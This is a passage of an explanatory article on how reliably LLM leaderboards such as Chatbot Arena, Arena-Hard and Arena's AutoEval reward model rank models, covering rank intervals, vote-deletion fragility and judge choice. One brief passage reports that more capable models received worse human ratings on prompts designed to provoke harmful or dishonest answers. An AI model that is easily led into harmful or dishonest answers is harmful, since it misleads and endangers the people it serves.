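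*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) looked for cycles in 15,001 decisive Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of models. It measured how far the votes departed from the Bradley–Terry rule that leads add up, then compared the result with 2,000 simulated sets of votes that followed the rule except for sampling noise. Only 0.8% of the simulated sets departed from the rule at least as far as the real votes did. The paper acknowledges that mixing different prompts and voters could have caused the departure, as in the example.

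The cycles seem to be small. Bakshi and colleagues tried a model that can represent them using four extra numbers per language model, but it predicted new votes almost no better than plain Bradley–Terry scores. Sampling error is a much bigger problem when comparing neighboring models on the leaderboard.

### From uncertain scores to uncertain ranks

A small error in a model's score can cause a large error in its rank when many models have similar scores. Neuhof and Benjamini calculated 95% intervals for the ranks of 45 models in a 2025 release of Arena votes. They tested the difference between each pair of models and corrected for multiple tests. If 3 models are significantly better than a given model and 30 are significantly worse, the interval for its rank is 4 to 15.

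The scores had intervals of about ±6 to ±12 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly first, 44 points ahead of the next model. OpenAI's o3 was second, but its true rank could have been from 2 to 7. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 was eleventh, with a rank interval from 9 to 20. About half of the rank intervals matched the rank spreads that Arena reports, and the others were wider.

Readers often compare two models by checking whether their score intervals overlap, but this test misses some statistically significant differences. If two scores have independent standard errors of 3.5 points each, each interval extends about 7 points to either side. The intervals overlap until the gap reaches about 14 points, but the difference is significant from about 10. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) recommends calculating intervals for the score differences, because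 ranks depend only on those differences.

The original Chatbot Arena ranking set a model's rank at one plus the number of models whose entire confidence intervals lay above its own. This rarely ranks a model too low, but it can rank one too high, and models with overlapping intervals often share a rank. Models also share ranks on SEAL Showdown, a live leaderboard from Scale AI. Its 26 models, with between 7,400 and 23,800 votes each, occupy only 16 distinct ranks.

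The bootstrap, which resamples the votes and records how each model's rank varies, can be unreliable when some models are equally good. In simulations by Neuhof and Benjamini, its 95% rank intervals covered the true ranks 98% of the time when all models differed in quality, but only 66% of the time when some were exactly equal. Their own method reached 98% even with equal models.

A developer choosing a model may not need exact ranks. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026) sorts models into those that are certainly among the best K, those that certainly are not, and those that can't be classified without more votes.

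Some variation in a model's rank reflects real differences in how well it does on different tasks. A model may rank third for code and twentieth for fiction, and more votes will only confirm this. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore distinguish the uncertainty in a model's average performance, which shrinks as data accumulates, from the spread of its ranks across tasks, which may not shrink.

### Can two votes change the leader?

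Huang and colleagues asked how few votes someone would have to delete to change the top model on a leaderboard. They couldn't try every combination, since even two votes out of 57,477 can be chosen in 1.65 billion ways. Their method estimates the effect of each vote separately:

1. Fit the Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes.
2. Take a model from inside the top group and one from outside it, starting with the closest pair.
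3. For each vote, estimate how much the gap between the two would change if that vote were missing. Surprising results have a larger effect, and any single vote has a smaller effect when the models have many others.
4. Delete the votes that do most to keep the higher model ahead.
5. Fit the scores again to the remaining votes and check whether the order has really changed.

The last step ensures that every reversal Huang and colleagues report is real. But the method can miss reversals, because some votes have a large effect only when deleted together, so it can show that a ranking is fragile but not that it is robust.

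They applied it to Chatbot Arena, to three specialized arenas for images, web design and search, and to human votes on the answers to MT-Bench's 80 questions. They also applied it to two sports for comparison. In the table, "shared ranks" means that models with overlapping intervals share first place, and the number is how many deletions it takes to change which models share it.

| Data | Deletions that change the leader | Share of all results | Deletions with shared ranks | Leader kept after random 1% deletion |
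|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% | 29 | 77% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% | not tested | 100% |
| Chatbot Arena, LLM judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% | 75 | 100% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% | 125 | 100% |
| WebDev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% | 160 | 100% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% | 25 | 100% |
| MT-Bench, LLM judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% | 40 | 100% |
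| ATP tennis | 6 of 278 | 2.2% | not tested | 100% |
| MT-Bench, expert votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% | 92 | 100% |

Both Chatbot Arena votes were losses by GPT-4-0125-preview to much weaker models. One prompt asked how to make Python classes that people can install, and the other asked for C++ projects to put on a student's CV. Removing the two votes makes GPT-4-0125-preview swap places with GPT-4-1106-preview, an earlier version. The paper is inconsistent about which of them led originally, but GPT-4-0125-preview must have been second, because removing a model's losses can only help it. When GPT-5.1 was used to compare the answers, it predicted that most users would have preferred GPT-4-0125-preview's both times. That does not make the votes invalid, since a live evaluation is supposed to include people with unusual preferences.

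Deleting three votes changed which models were in the top five, and deleting one changed the top ten.

These results are less serious than they sound because the two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied, as the last column shows. Deleting a random 1% of votes shifts the gap between two models by about a tenth of its standard error. If this reverses the order in 23% of trials, the gap must be only about 7% of its standard error. A completely new set of votes would have been almost equally likely to put either version first. An ordinary confidence interval would also have shown that the order was uncertain, and if tied models shared a rank, both versions would have been first.

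A lead can be reliable even if deleting a small percentage of the votes would reverse it. Suppose A beats B by 5,098 votes to 4,902. This lead is just significant at the 95% level, and deleting 197 of A's wins, or 2% of the votes, reverses it. With a million votes, a lead of 500,980 to 499,020 is equally significant, but deleting 0.2% of the votes reverses it. The percentage falls as the number of votes grows, even though the statistical evidence for A is the same. Sampling error measures how much a result would vary if a different random sample of people had voted, while worst-case deletion removes the votes that most support that result after it is known.

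Worst-case deletion doesn't assume that votes are independent, so it is still useful when they aren't. When models could share ranks, deleting 29 votes was enough to bring another model into first place on Chatbot Arena. One visitor could easily cast that many, and a standard interval would treat them as votes from 29 different people. Developers can also read the votes the method finds and check whether they look like spam.

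Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench was more robust because experts voted on carefully written questions. This may be part of the reason, but MT-Bench was also fairly robust with an LLM judge. MT-Bench compared only six models, and a wide gap at the top makes any ranking harder to overturn. In Chatbot Arena, removing every vote that involved the second-place model raised the number of deletions needed to overturn the ranking from 2 to 38. The NBA ranking was fragile even though basketball scores don't depend on anyone's taste, which also suggests that the difference isn't only due to the voters. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of expert voters from that of wider gaps.

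### What vote noise does to a benchmark's correlation

In the bias-and-noise model, even a perfect proxy reached a correlation of only 0.83 with the live scores of close rivals. Setting the proxy's bias and noise to zero gives the general limit:

maximum correlation = q / √(q² + n²)

where q is the standard deviation of the models' true quality (15 points for the close rivals) and n is that of the live noise (10 points). With 1,000 votes per model the noise would be about 11 points and the maximum 0.81. With 10,000 votes it would be 0.97.

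Neuhof and Benjamini list scores that allow a rough check on real models. Scores for the models ranked second to eighth have a standard deviation of 6.7 points, and their intervals imply noise of about 3.9 points. Noise therefore accounts for about a third of the variance, and even a perfect benchmark would have a correlation of only about 0.8 with these scores. Seven models are too few for a precise estimate, but a correlation of 0.7 among them would give a developer little reason to reject a benchmark.

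A second live evaluation would predict the first less accurately than the perfect proxy would, because it has noise of its own. If model quality has a standard deviation of 15 points and each set of votes has noise of 10, the two sets would have a correlation of 225/325, or 0.69. A static benchmark with a correlation of 0.75 would therefore predict the first live ranking better than a second live evaluation would. This holds only if the benchmark's errors are independent of the votes. A reward model trained on the same votes can learn some of their noise and exceed the perfect proxy's correlation without predicting new votes any better.

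The correlation is also uncertain because it comes from a limited number of models. Fisher's transformation gives an approximate interval for a Pearson correlation r over k models. It converts r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(k − 3). For a correlation of 0.94 over 20 models, z is 1.74 and its standard error is 0.243, so the 95% interval for z runs from 1.26 to 2.21. Converting back gives a correlation between 0.85 and 0.98.

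| Models compared | 95% interval around a correlation of 0.94 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 to 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.85 to 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.90 to 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.91 to 0.96 |

The interval for Spearman's correlation is slightly wider. Collecting more votes on the same 20 models does not narrow it much, because the main uncertainty is whether another 20 models would behave like these. The interval is probably still too narrow, since the formula treats the models as independent and several are often versions of one another.

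Small differences between published correlations are therefore weak evidence that one benchmark is better than another. A correlation of 0.90 over 20 models has an interval from 0.76 to 0.96, which overlaps most of the interval for 0.94. If both benchmarks tested the same models, a developer can compare them more precisely by resampling the models many times and recording how often each benchmark has the higher correlation. Resampling whole families of models, rather than individual models, avoids counting near-copies as independent evidence.

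## How well do fixed prompt sets scored by a model reproduce live rankings?

Across a wide range of models, benchmarks with fixed prompts and an LLM judge usually reach a rank correlation of about 0.9 with Chatbot Arena, which is high enough for discarding weak models. This is less impressive given that multiple-choice exams can reach similar correlations and that agreement is worse among closely ranked models.

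### How Arena-Hard works

The people who ran Chatbot Arena built Arena-Hard to predict its ranking, so it is a good test of how close a fixed benchmark can get. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* introduced it in April 2024. They started with 200,000 prompts from visitors to the site. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, describe how they cut these down to 500:

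1. Remove duplicates, conversations with several turns, and prompts that aren't in English.
2. Group similar prompts automatically, which gives about 4,000 topics.
3. Have GPT-4-Turbo give each prompt one point for each of seven qualities: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world use.
4. Discard prompts with fewer than 6 points and topics that average fewer than 5.
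5. Pick 250 of the remaining topics at random and take two prompts from each.

On a seven-point scale of how demanding a prompt is, "Yo, what up my brother" scored zero and a request for a program that counts the faces in each frame of a video scored seven. When a cheaper model scored 75,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, only 18% reached 6 points, so Arena-Hard represents roughly the most demanding fifth of the site's traffic.

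To test a new model, a developer collects its answers to the 500 prompts. GPT-4-Turbo compares each one with an answer from a fixed baseline, the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The judge writes its own answer first, then chooses one of five verdicts, from a clear win for one side to a clear win for the other. It judges each pair twice, with the order swapped, because LLM judges can favor whichever answer comes first. A Bradley–Terry model turns the 1,000 verdicts into an expected win rate against the baseline. The test costs $20 to $25.

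Hard prompts widen the gaps between models. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts the Chatbot Arena gap between the baseline and Qwen1.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, at about 40 points. On Arena-Hard, Qwen wins 36.1% against the baseline, which corresponds to a gap of 99 points. Ruling out that two models are equally good takes about 290 head-to-head votes when the gap is 40 points, but only 46 when it is 99. Part of the widening comes from the scoring, which gives clear wins extra weight. The wider gaps are how Arena-Hard's 500 prompts can separate models about as well as the many thousands of votes behind a live score.

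### Similar correlations, very different agreement

LMSYS compared three benchmarks with Chatbot Arena's English ranking of 20 leading models. Besides Spearman's correlation and separability, they calculated an agreement score that takes confidence intervals into account. The score is an average over the model pairs that Chatbot Arena separates at 95% confidence. For each pair, a benchmark gets +1 if it separates the models in the same order, −1 if in the opposite order, and 0 if its own intervals overlap.

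| April 2024 results | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (length-controlled) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's correlation with Chatbot Arena | 0.913 | 0.908 | 0.941 |
| Agreement at 95% confidence | 26.1% | 81.2% | 89.1% |
| Separability | 22.6% | 83.2% | 87.4% |
| Model pairs separated, out of 190 | 43 | 158 | 166 |
| Forecast error (Brier score, lower is better) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

MT-Bench has a low agreement score because it could not confidently separate most pairs of models. Chatbot Arena separated about 163 of the 190 pairs, so an agreement of 26.1% means that MT-Bench separated about 43 more pairs correctly than incorrectly. It separated only 43 pairs in total, so nearly all of them must have been in the right order. It scored zero on the other 120 or so, even when the model that voters preferred had the higher average. Spearman's correlation ignores confidence intervals, so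 it gives full credit for pairs whose averages are in the right order.

By the same arithmetic, AlpacaEval could have separated as many as 13 pairs in the wrong order, and Arena-Hard as many as 9. The correlation is therefore more useful to a developer who will choose the higher-scoring model whatever the margin, while agreement is more useful to one who wants to know which results are reliable enough to act on without a live test.

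The Brier score in the last row combines accuracy and confidence. It treats a benchmark's results as forecasts of the probability that one model is better than another, and averages their squared errors. A 90% forecast has a squared error of 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, while a 50% forecast always has one of 0.25. MT-Bench has a better Brier score than AlpacaEval, even though its agreement is only a third as high, because confident mistakes add so much error.

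LMSYS also calculated a Brier score of 0.08 for a random sample of 20,000 human votes among the same 20 models. So Arena-Hard predicted the full live ranking about as well as 2,000 votes per model would have. This is good evidence that it was a useful substitute for live votes on those 20 models at that time.

The confidence intervals for these scores may be too narrow because they come from resampling prompts as if each were independent. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) found that models' results on different prompts are correlated, partly because some prompts have similar meanings. Accounting for these correlations changed the rankings on major benchmarks. Arena-Hard takes two prompts from each topic, so its 500 prompts probably provide less evidence than 500 independent prompts would.

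The small differences between the correlations are not stable, as expected with only 20 models. Li and colleagues later recalculated the correlations for the same models and the same Chatbot Arena ranking, and got 0.899 for MT-Bench and 0.919 for AlpacaEval, which reverses the order of the two benchmarks. Few benchmark developers check whether such differences could be due to chance. Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters* reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 16% used statistical tests in their comparisons.

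The definition of agreement also changed. Li and colleagues define it as an average over all model pairs that scores zero for any pair that either the benchmark or Chatbot Arena can't separate. Chatbot Arena separates 85.8% of pairs, so no benchmark could score above that under this definition, yet they report 90.9% for Arena-Hard. The published figures must still follow the April definition.

### The judge and the scoring method

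Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval differ in their prompts, their verdict scales and the way they combine verdicts, so comparing them doesn't show which difference matters. Gao and colleagues varied each separately. They had 12 LLM judges assess 18 models on both sets of prompts, then compared the resulting rankings with Chatbot Arena's. The table gives Spearman correlations for seven of the judges when they simply chose the better answer and a Bradley–Terry model combined their verdicts.

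| Judge | AlpacaEval's prompts | Arena-Hard's prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.13 | 0.28 |

Better prompts helped weak judges most. A large modern model isn't necessarily a good judge, since Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B are nearly the same size but scored 0.90 and 0.49 when judging the same answers.

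Gao and colleagues conclude that Arena-Hard's prompts always give a higher correlation than AlpacaEval's, but their detailed results for four judges contain five exceptions among 48 combinations. All five occur when Llama 3.1 70B or Mixtral grades answers one at a time, so the conclusion holds only for direct comparisons.

The method used to turn grades into a ranking can matter as much as the choice of judge. When Llama 3.1 70B graded single answers to AlpacaEval's prompts, the correlation with the live ranking was 0.18 using each model's median grade and 0.56 using its mean. Gao and colleagues then turned the same grades into comparisons, so that a model won a prompt if its grade was higher than its opponent's, and the correlation rose to 0.88. Weaker judges give most answers nearly the same grade, so the averages barely differ. If almost every answer gets an 8, almost every model has a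 median of 8, but the comparisons still count the prompts on which one model got an 8 and the other a 7. With GPT-4o as the judge and Arena-Hard's prompts, the mean worked slightly better than comparisons (0.96 against 0.94).

Arena-Hard's use of five verdicts may be a mistake. In a similar setup, with GPT-4-Turbo comparing each answer with the baseline's, using five verdicts gave a correlation of 0.89, while simply choosing the better answer gave 0.93. LMSYS had adopted the five verdicts because they helped separate models, so this choice may have made the benchmark better at separating models but less accurate.

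Using the baseline, however, saves a lot of money and loses little accuracy. Comparing every pair of 18 models on 500 prompts in both orders takes 153,000 verdicts, while comparing each model with a baseline takes about 18,000. When GPT-4-Turbo chose the better answer, the correlation fell only from 0.94 to 0.93. Gao and colleagues also found that, for a fixed number of verdicts, using more prompts works better than making more comparisons per prompt.

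Li and colleagues found that the choice of judge matters just as much on Arena-Hard itself. Across their 20 models, the correlation was 0.95 with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, 0.93 with GPT-4-Turbo, 0.77 with Claude 3 Opus and 0.71 with Llama 3 70B. Claude separated 84% of model pairs, almost as many as GPT-4-Turbo, so most of its errors came from bias rather than noise. LMSYS read through the disagreements and found that Claude penalized small errors in code and mathematics less.

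### The choice of models

*Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera et al., 2024) analyzed more than 40 benchmarks and found that the measured agreement between two benchmarks depends on the choice of models. Kendall's correlation between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on how many models were included. At 0.65, the two benchmarks order about one pair of models in six differently, and at 0.99 only one in 200. For the smallest sets of models, the standard deviation of the correlation approached 0.25.

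Published figures for AlpacaEval vary in the same way. Gao and colleagues cite a Spearman correlation of around 0.95 as typical for AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, while LMSYS got 0.908 for AlpacaEval with its 20 models. Range restriction could explain the difference.

Perlitz and colleagues found lower correlations between benchmarks for models that were neighbors in the ranking, such as the third to the seventh, than for random sets of models. The top three models were almost never the same across benchmarks.

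Some of that may come from noise in the live votes. Gao and colleagues excluded such noise from their own test by using only pairs of models whose order Chatbot Arena's votes had settled. As they limited the pairs to smaller gaps in Arena score, the match got sharply worse for almost every judge and scoring method. With GPT-4o judging answers to AlpacaEval's prompts, Kendall's correlation was about 0.25 lower for models roughly 40 points apart, which means the benchmark reversed an extra 12 or 13 pairs in every hundred. Because the votes had settled the order of these pairs, the extra reversals were the benchmark's errors. Such errors may be less common between versions of one model, whose biases can partly cancel.

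Perlitz and colleagues recommend testing a benchmark on at least 10 randomly chosen models and reporting the correlation separately for groups of 5, 10 and 20 neighboring models. They warn against using one cutoff for all types of correlation. In their data, Pearson's correlation was typically 0.21 plus 0.86 times Kendall's, so a Kendall correlation of 0.70 and a Pearson correlation of 0.81 indicate about the same level of agreement.

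They also recommend comparing a new benchmark with the average of several established ones to get steadier results. This doesn't suit a developer who wants to predict human votes, because it measures agreement with other automatic scores, which may have the same biases. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that whether two benchmarks both used an LLM judge was a better predictor of similar results than whether they tested the same concept. Two LLM-judged benchmarks can therefore agree closely without either one matching human preferences.

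### Would an ordinary exam do as well?

A preference benchmark is worth its extra cost only if it predicts votes better than a simple exam. In *Auto Arena of LLMs*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues compared several benchmarks with Chatbot Arena, using models that appeared on both leaderboards. The Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.903 for length-controlled AlpacaEval, 0.893 for MT-Bench and 0.901 for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. With only about 13 models, each correlation has a confidence interval from roughly 0.7 to 0.97, so the comparison can't show that the three predict votes equally well, but it gives no sign that the preference benchmarks did better.

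*LiveBench* (2024), which scores models against known correct answers, had a correlation of 0.91 with Chatbot Arena. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks Through Perplexity in the Wild* finds that, across 89 benchmarks and 32 models, results on different benchmarks are almost all highly correlated. The likely reason is the common cause from the medical analogy, which would let nearly any sensible test rank a broad range of models roughly correctly.

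Other data are more favorable to preference benchmarks. Across 20 randomly chosen models, Perlitz and colleagues found a Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena of 0.87 for MT-Bench, 0.82 for AlpacaEval and 0.76 for the MMLU exam. At those correlations, about 6, 9 and 12 of every hundred model pairs are ranked in the opposite order. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages several exams, had a correlation of only 0.36. A preference benchmark may therefore add some information, but a developer should judge it by how much its correlation exceeds an exam's on the same models, rather than by the size of its correlation alone.

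*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura et al., 2025) is the largest study comparing ordinary benchmarks with human ratings, but it is less informative than its size suggests. In it, 2,104 paid annotators compared four Llama 2 chat models with GPT-3.5, rating more than 13,000 conversations on prompts that ranged from recipes to code. Most of the correlations between these ratings and the models' scores on 160 benchmarks were high.

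But the study has only four models, which belong to one family and differ mainly in size, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. A benchmark will therefore correlate with the human ratings if larger models do better on both. Four models can also be ranked in only 24 ways, so if all 160 benchmarks ranked them at random, about seven would match a given human ranking exactly.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried to predict the ratings of each of the four models from about 150 benchmark scores, using a linear formula fitted to the other three. Most predictions were close, but they warn against reading too much into this, since with so few models the formula may not work for other families. They also found that three underlying dimensions account for all the correlations between benchmarks and ratings, and took this as a sign of real structure. But four models can't produce more than three dimensions,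 because once the average is subtracted from four scores, any three determine the fourth.

A benchmark that predicts overall preference can still rank models in the wrong order for one kind of prompt. On safety and on prompts designed to provoke harmful or dishonest answers, models with higher benchmark scores got worse human ratings. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to lead into harmful answers, or that the safety benchmarks may be poor. Ratings of help with language, such as making a sentence friendlier, were unrelated to most benchmarks.

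### How circular is the match?

Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena, whose rankings it is meant to predict. This might explain its success, since the benchmark could match the preferences of Chatbot Arena's voters but not those of other people.

When Li and colleagues replaced Arena-Hard's prompts with 500 random prompts from Chatbot Arena, which represent the site's traffic much better, the correlation with the live ranking fell from 0.947 to 0.647. A second random set gave 0.725. They also applied their selection method to WildChat, a collection of conversations between ChatGPT and its users. The 250 prompts it selected reached a correlation of 0.915 with Chatbot Arena, compared with 0.455 for 250 random WildChat prompts. So the match depends mostly on choosing demanding prompts, which can come from another platform.

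Surprisingly, a random sample of live prompts reproduces the live ranking badly. The random Chatbot Arena sets separated about 75% of model pairs, almost as many as the 80.5% that Arena-Hard separated in the same test, so the poor match is not explained by too few prompts. The judge must have consistently favored the wrong models. A plausible reason is that answers to easy prompts differ mainly in style, and GPT-4-Turbo judges style differently from the voters. On hard prompts, some answers are wrong, and a strong judge can often detect the errors.

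The circularity is more serious in the choice of which live ranking to compare against. Li and colleagues report a 98.6% correlation with human preference rankings in their abstract, but they also report lower figures for the same 20 models against other versions of the live ranking.

| Live ranking used as the target | Spearman's correlation | Pairs in the opposite order, out of 190 |
|---|---|---|
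| All English prompts | 0.932 | 19 |
| Hard English prompts | 0.967 | 12 |
| Hard English prompts, with style control on both sides | 0.986 | 6 |

The errors fall by two-thirds as the target becomes more like the benchmark. Each comparison is legitimate by itself. A company whose users ask difficult technical questions may well care most about the hard-prompt ranking. But 0.986 doesn't measure how well Arena-Hard predicts the average visitor's preferences.

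Whether AlpacaEval or MT-Bench looks better can also depend on which live ranking they are compared with. AlpacaEval agreed with the all-English ranking on the order of 169 model pairs, and MT-Bench agreed on 156. On the style-controlled ranking for hard prompts, AlpacaEval agreed on 162 pairs and MT-Bench on 169.

Choosing among several judges can also inflate the measured agreement with live rankings. Li and colleagues combined GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the two judges that matched Chatbot Arena best, and the correlation rose to 0.965. But they chose and tested the combination on the same 20 models. When a developer tries several designs and keeps the best, part of its lead is usually luck and will not carry over to the next set of models.

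A better test would use models that played no part in the benchmark's design. Li and colleagues list Arena-Hard scores for newer models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, but don't report how well these scores match the live ranking. *EvalBuilder* (2026), which tests whether language models can build benchmarks, sets out a suitable protocol. It hides the reference scores of some models during construction and checks whether the finished benchmark ranks those models correctly.

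Even this test may be too easy if the hidden models are of the same generation as the visible ones. A developer can run a stricter test with almost no extra work: fix the prompts, judge and scoring, wait until Arena has ranked 20 new models, and calculate the correlation with Arena's ranking once. Giving the same 20 models an exam would show how much of the match comes from general ability.

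## Can a reward model trained on live votes replace new votes?

A reward model trained on live votes can probably replace new votes for a few months after training, unless the models being compared are nearly tied. Arena trained a reward model on its own votes and used it to score models released later, and the scores closely matched the live ranking. But nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the test, and the match should get worse as voters, prompts and models change.

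### How AutoEval works

Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) dates the launch of AutoEval, which ranks a new model before people have voted on it, to July 30, 2026. Arena describes the method as follows:

1. Train a reward model on millions of live votes, so that it can give any answer to any prompt a single score.
2. Sample real prompts and answers from the live site.
3. For each prompt, keep one model's answer and have the new model write the other.
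4. Score both answers and turn the difference into a vote.
5. Combine these votes with people's votes on other models, and calculate Arena scores in the usual way.

AutoEval is therefore only partly static. It replaces human votes on the new model, but the prompts and the opponents' answers still come from the live site. Human votes also still set the other models' scores. The leaderboard labels the result "AutoEval" and updates it once enough people have voted.

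The reward model's vote is a probability rather than a win or a loss. It comes from applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the scores (r) of the two answers:

soft vote = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_new − r_opponent)))

Suppose the new model's answer scores 0.5 higher than its opponent's on one prompt, 0.2 lower on a second and 1.0 higher on a third. The soft votes are 0.62, 0.45 and 0.73, which average 0.60. If these were the only votes, the new model would be 71 points ahead of that opponent.

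Soft votes are much less noisy than human votes. A human vote is 0 or 1, so when the average is 0.60, the variance is 0.24. The three soft votes have a variance of 0.013, and with that variance 100 soft votes would measure the average as precisely as about 1,800 human votes. This helps explain how AutoEval can rank a model in under an hour. However, this precision does not correct the error if the reward model consistently overrates the new model.

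The reward model's probabilities also have to be calibrated to live votes. Suppose a developer trains the reward model only on decisive votes, but 35% of live votes are ties. If ties count as half a win, the human average in the example would be 0.57 rather than 0.60, and the lead would be 46 points rather than 71. The reward model would predict the right winner but overstate the new model's lead by 25 points. Arena says it has to model ties explicitly for this reason.

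### Arena's test

Arena trained a reward model on data through April 2026 and used it to score all the models released after that date. This is close to the strict test that Arena-Hard never had, because the reward model could not have learned from votes on these models, except any that were already on the site under codenames.

The correlation between the AutoEval ranking and the live ranking was above 0.98. AutoEval also picked the better model in over 90% of pairs when the models' live scores differed by more than 10 points, and in all pairs when they differed by more than 15.

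The correlation is less informative than it looks. If the models' quality has a standard deviation of 100 points and the live scores have noise of 5, a substitute with errors of 20 points would still reach a correlation of about 0.98, but it would put two models 20 points apart in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. If the models' quality had a standard deviation of only 15, the same noise in the live scores would limit even a perfect substitute to 0.95. So the test must have covered a wide range of models. This fits Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), which lists models added to the text leaderboard between May and July that range from Granite 4.1 8B, a small open model, to Claude Opus 5.

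The results for pairs are much better evidence. If AutoEval scores differ from live scores by a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the error in the gap between two models has a standard deviation of about 7 points. AutoEval would then agree with the live order in 92% of pairs that are 10 points apart and 98% of those 15 points apart, which is close to what Arena reports. Some of the 5-point error must come from noise in the live scores, which is about 3.5 points with 10,000 votes per model. Subtracting the variance of that noise leaves an error of about 3.6 points for AutoEval, so on this rough estimate it was about as accurate as 10,000 live votes per model.

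The estimate depends on a small number of pairs. AutoEval made no errors on pairs more than 15 points apart, so all its errors beyond 10 points must have been in pairs 10 to 15 points apart. Forty models make 780 pairs, but if their quality has a standard deviation of 100 points, only about 22 pairs fall in that range. Getting 20 of those 22 right would be 91% accuracy, with a confidence interval from about 71% to 99%.

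Arena calls models within 5 points statistically indistinguishable. If two live scores each have a standard error of 3.5 points and the models are really 3 points apart, the live ranking will put the weaker one first 27% of the time. A perfect substitute would then appear wrong on 27% of such pairs. Testing AutoEval on pairs this close would mostly measure the noise in the votes.

Arena's summary gives no accuracy for gaps between 5 and 10 points. The top two models in November 2026 were 7 points apart. Assuming the same error of 5 points per model, AutoEval would rank two models that far apart in the same order as live votes about 84% of the time. A developer can therefore use AutoEval to find the best few of 40 candidates, as Arena recommends, but can't be sure which of those is best, though a wrong choice among them would make little difference.

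It is also unclear which models were in the test. Arena compared more than 40, but its changelog lists only 16 additions to the text leaderboard between the start of May and AutoEval's launch. The list may be incomplete, or the other models may be unreleased versions that developers tested privately. If many of those versions were near-copies, they would add little independent evidence.

Arena has a commercial interest in a good result. LMArena (2026), as the company then called itself, names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the users of its evaluations and puts its annualized sales at over $30 million in December 2025. Arena (2026) reports $100 million six months later. Outsiders can't rerun the test because the reward model is private, but they can check it by saving the scores labeled "AutoEval" when models launch and comparing them with the live scores that replace them.

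### A second look at the reward models

A reward model can mispredict many single votes and still rank language models well, because random mistakes mostly cancel out in a ranking. Arena claims that its text reward model predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than Gemini 3 and GPT-5 do as judges. It found that these judges did poorly when neither answer was clearly better, which is common when strong models answer hard prompts.

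*DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to an independent test, though four of its nine authors work at Arena. It tested one of Arena's private reward models and a public one, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, on human votes that the private model had not seen in training, excluding ties. The margins below are 95% intervals calculated from the sample sizes.

| Prompts | Votes | Arena's reward model | Public reward model |
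|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% (±6) | 57.3% (±7) |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% (±6) | 70.8% (±8) |
| Other expert knowledge | 200 | 71.5% (±6) | 65.5% (±7) |
| Everyday questions | 376 | 74.2% (±4) | 59.6% (±5) |

Arena's reward model is about as accurate as could be expected, given that two experts agreed on 79% to 90% of comparisons in the early Chatbot Arena data. The public reward model was barely better than chance on coding. So reward models are not generally better than LLM judges. In PPE, GPT-4o as a judge predicted 67.7% of votes, more than any reward model in the earlier table.

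Training on the same platform's votes probably explains much of the advantage. Arena's reward model learned from over five million human preferences, so it had many chances to pick up what the platform's voters like. But it also has 32 billion parameters, compared with 8 billion for the public model, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of model size from that of training data.

Li, Huang and colleagues also had 18 models answer 200 to 300 Arena prompts in each of three subjects. They ranked the models by each reward model's scores and compared these rankings with Arena's public leaderboards for coding, mathematics and expert prompts. They did the same with benchmarks that have known answers, such as programming problems and competition mathematics. The table gives Spearman's correlations with the live rankings.

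| How the models were ranked | Coding | Mathematics | Other expert knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena's reward model | 0.851 | 0.860 | 0.874 |
| Public reward model | 0.511 | 0.536 | 0.247 |
| Benchmarks with known answers | 0.763 | 0.682 | 0.701 |
| Benchmarks and Arena's reward model | 0.845 | 0.703 | 0.833 |
| Benchmarks and public reward model | 0.789 | 0.692 | 0.657 |

A developer without access to Arena's votes would have done better with an ordinary exam than with the public reward model. Arena's reward model beat the exams in all three subjects, but the margins are uncertain because there were only 18 models. With that few, a correlation of 0.86 has a confidence interval from about 0.66 to 0.95.

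The last two rows come from DualEval itself, which fits exam results and preferences together. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b and a sharpness a. The chance that a model answers an exam question correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

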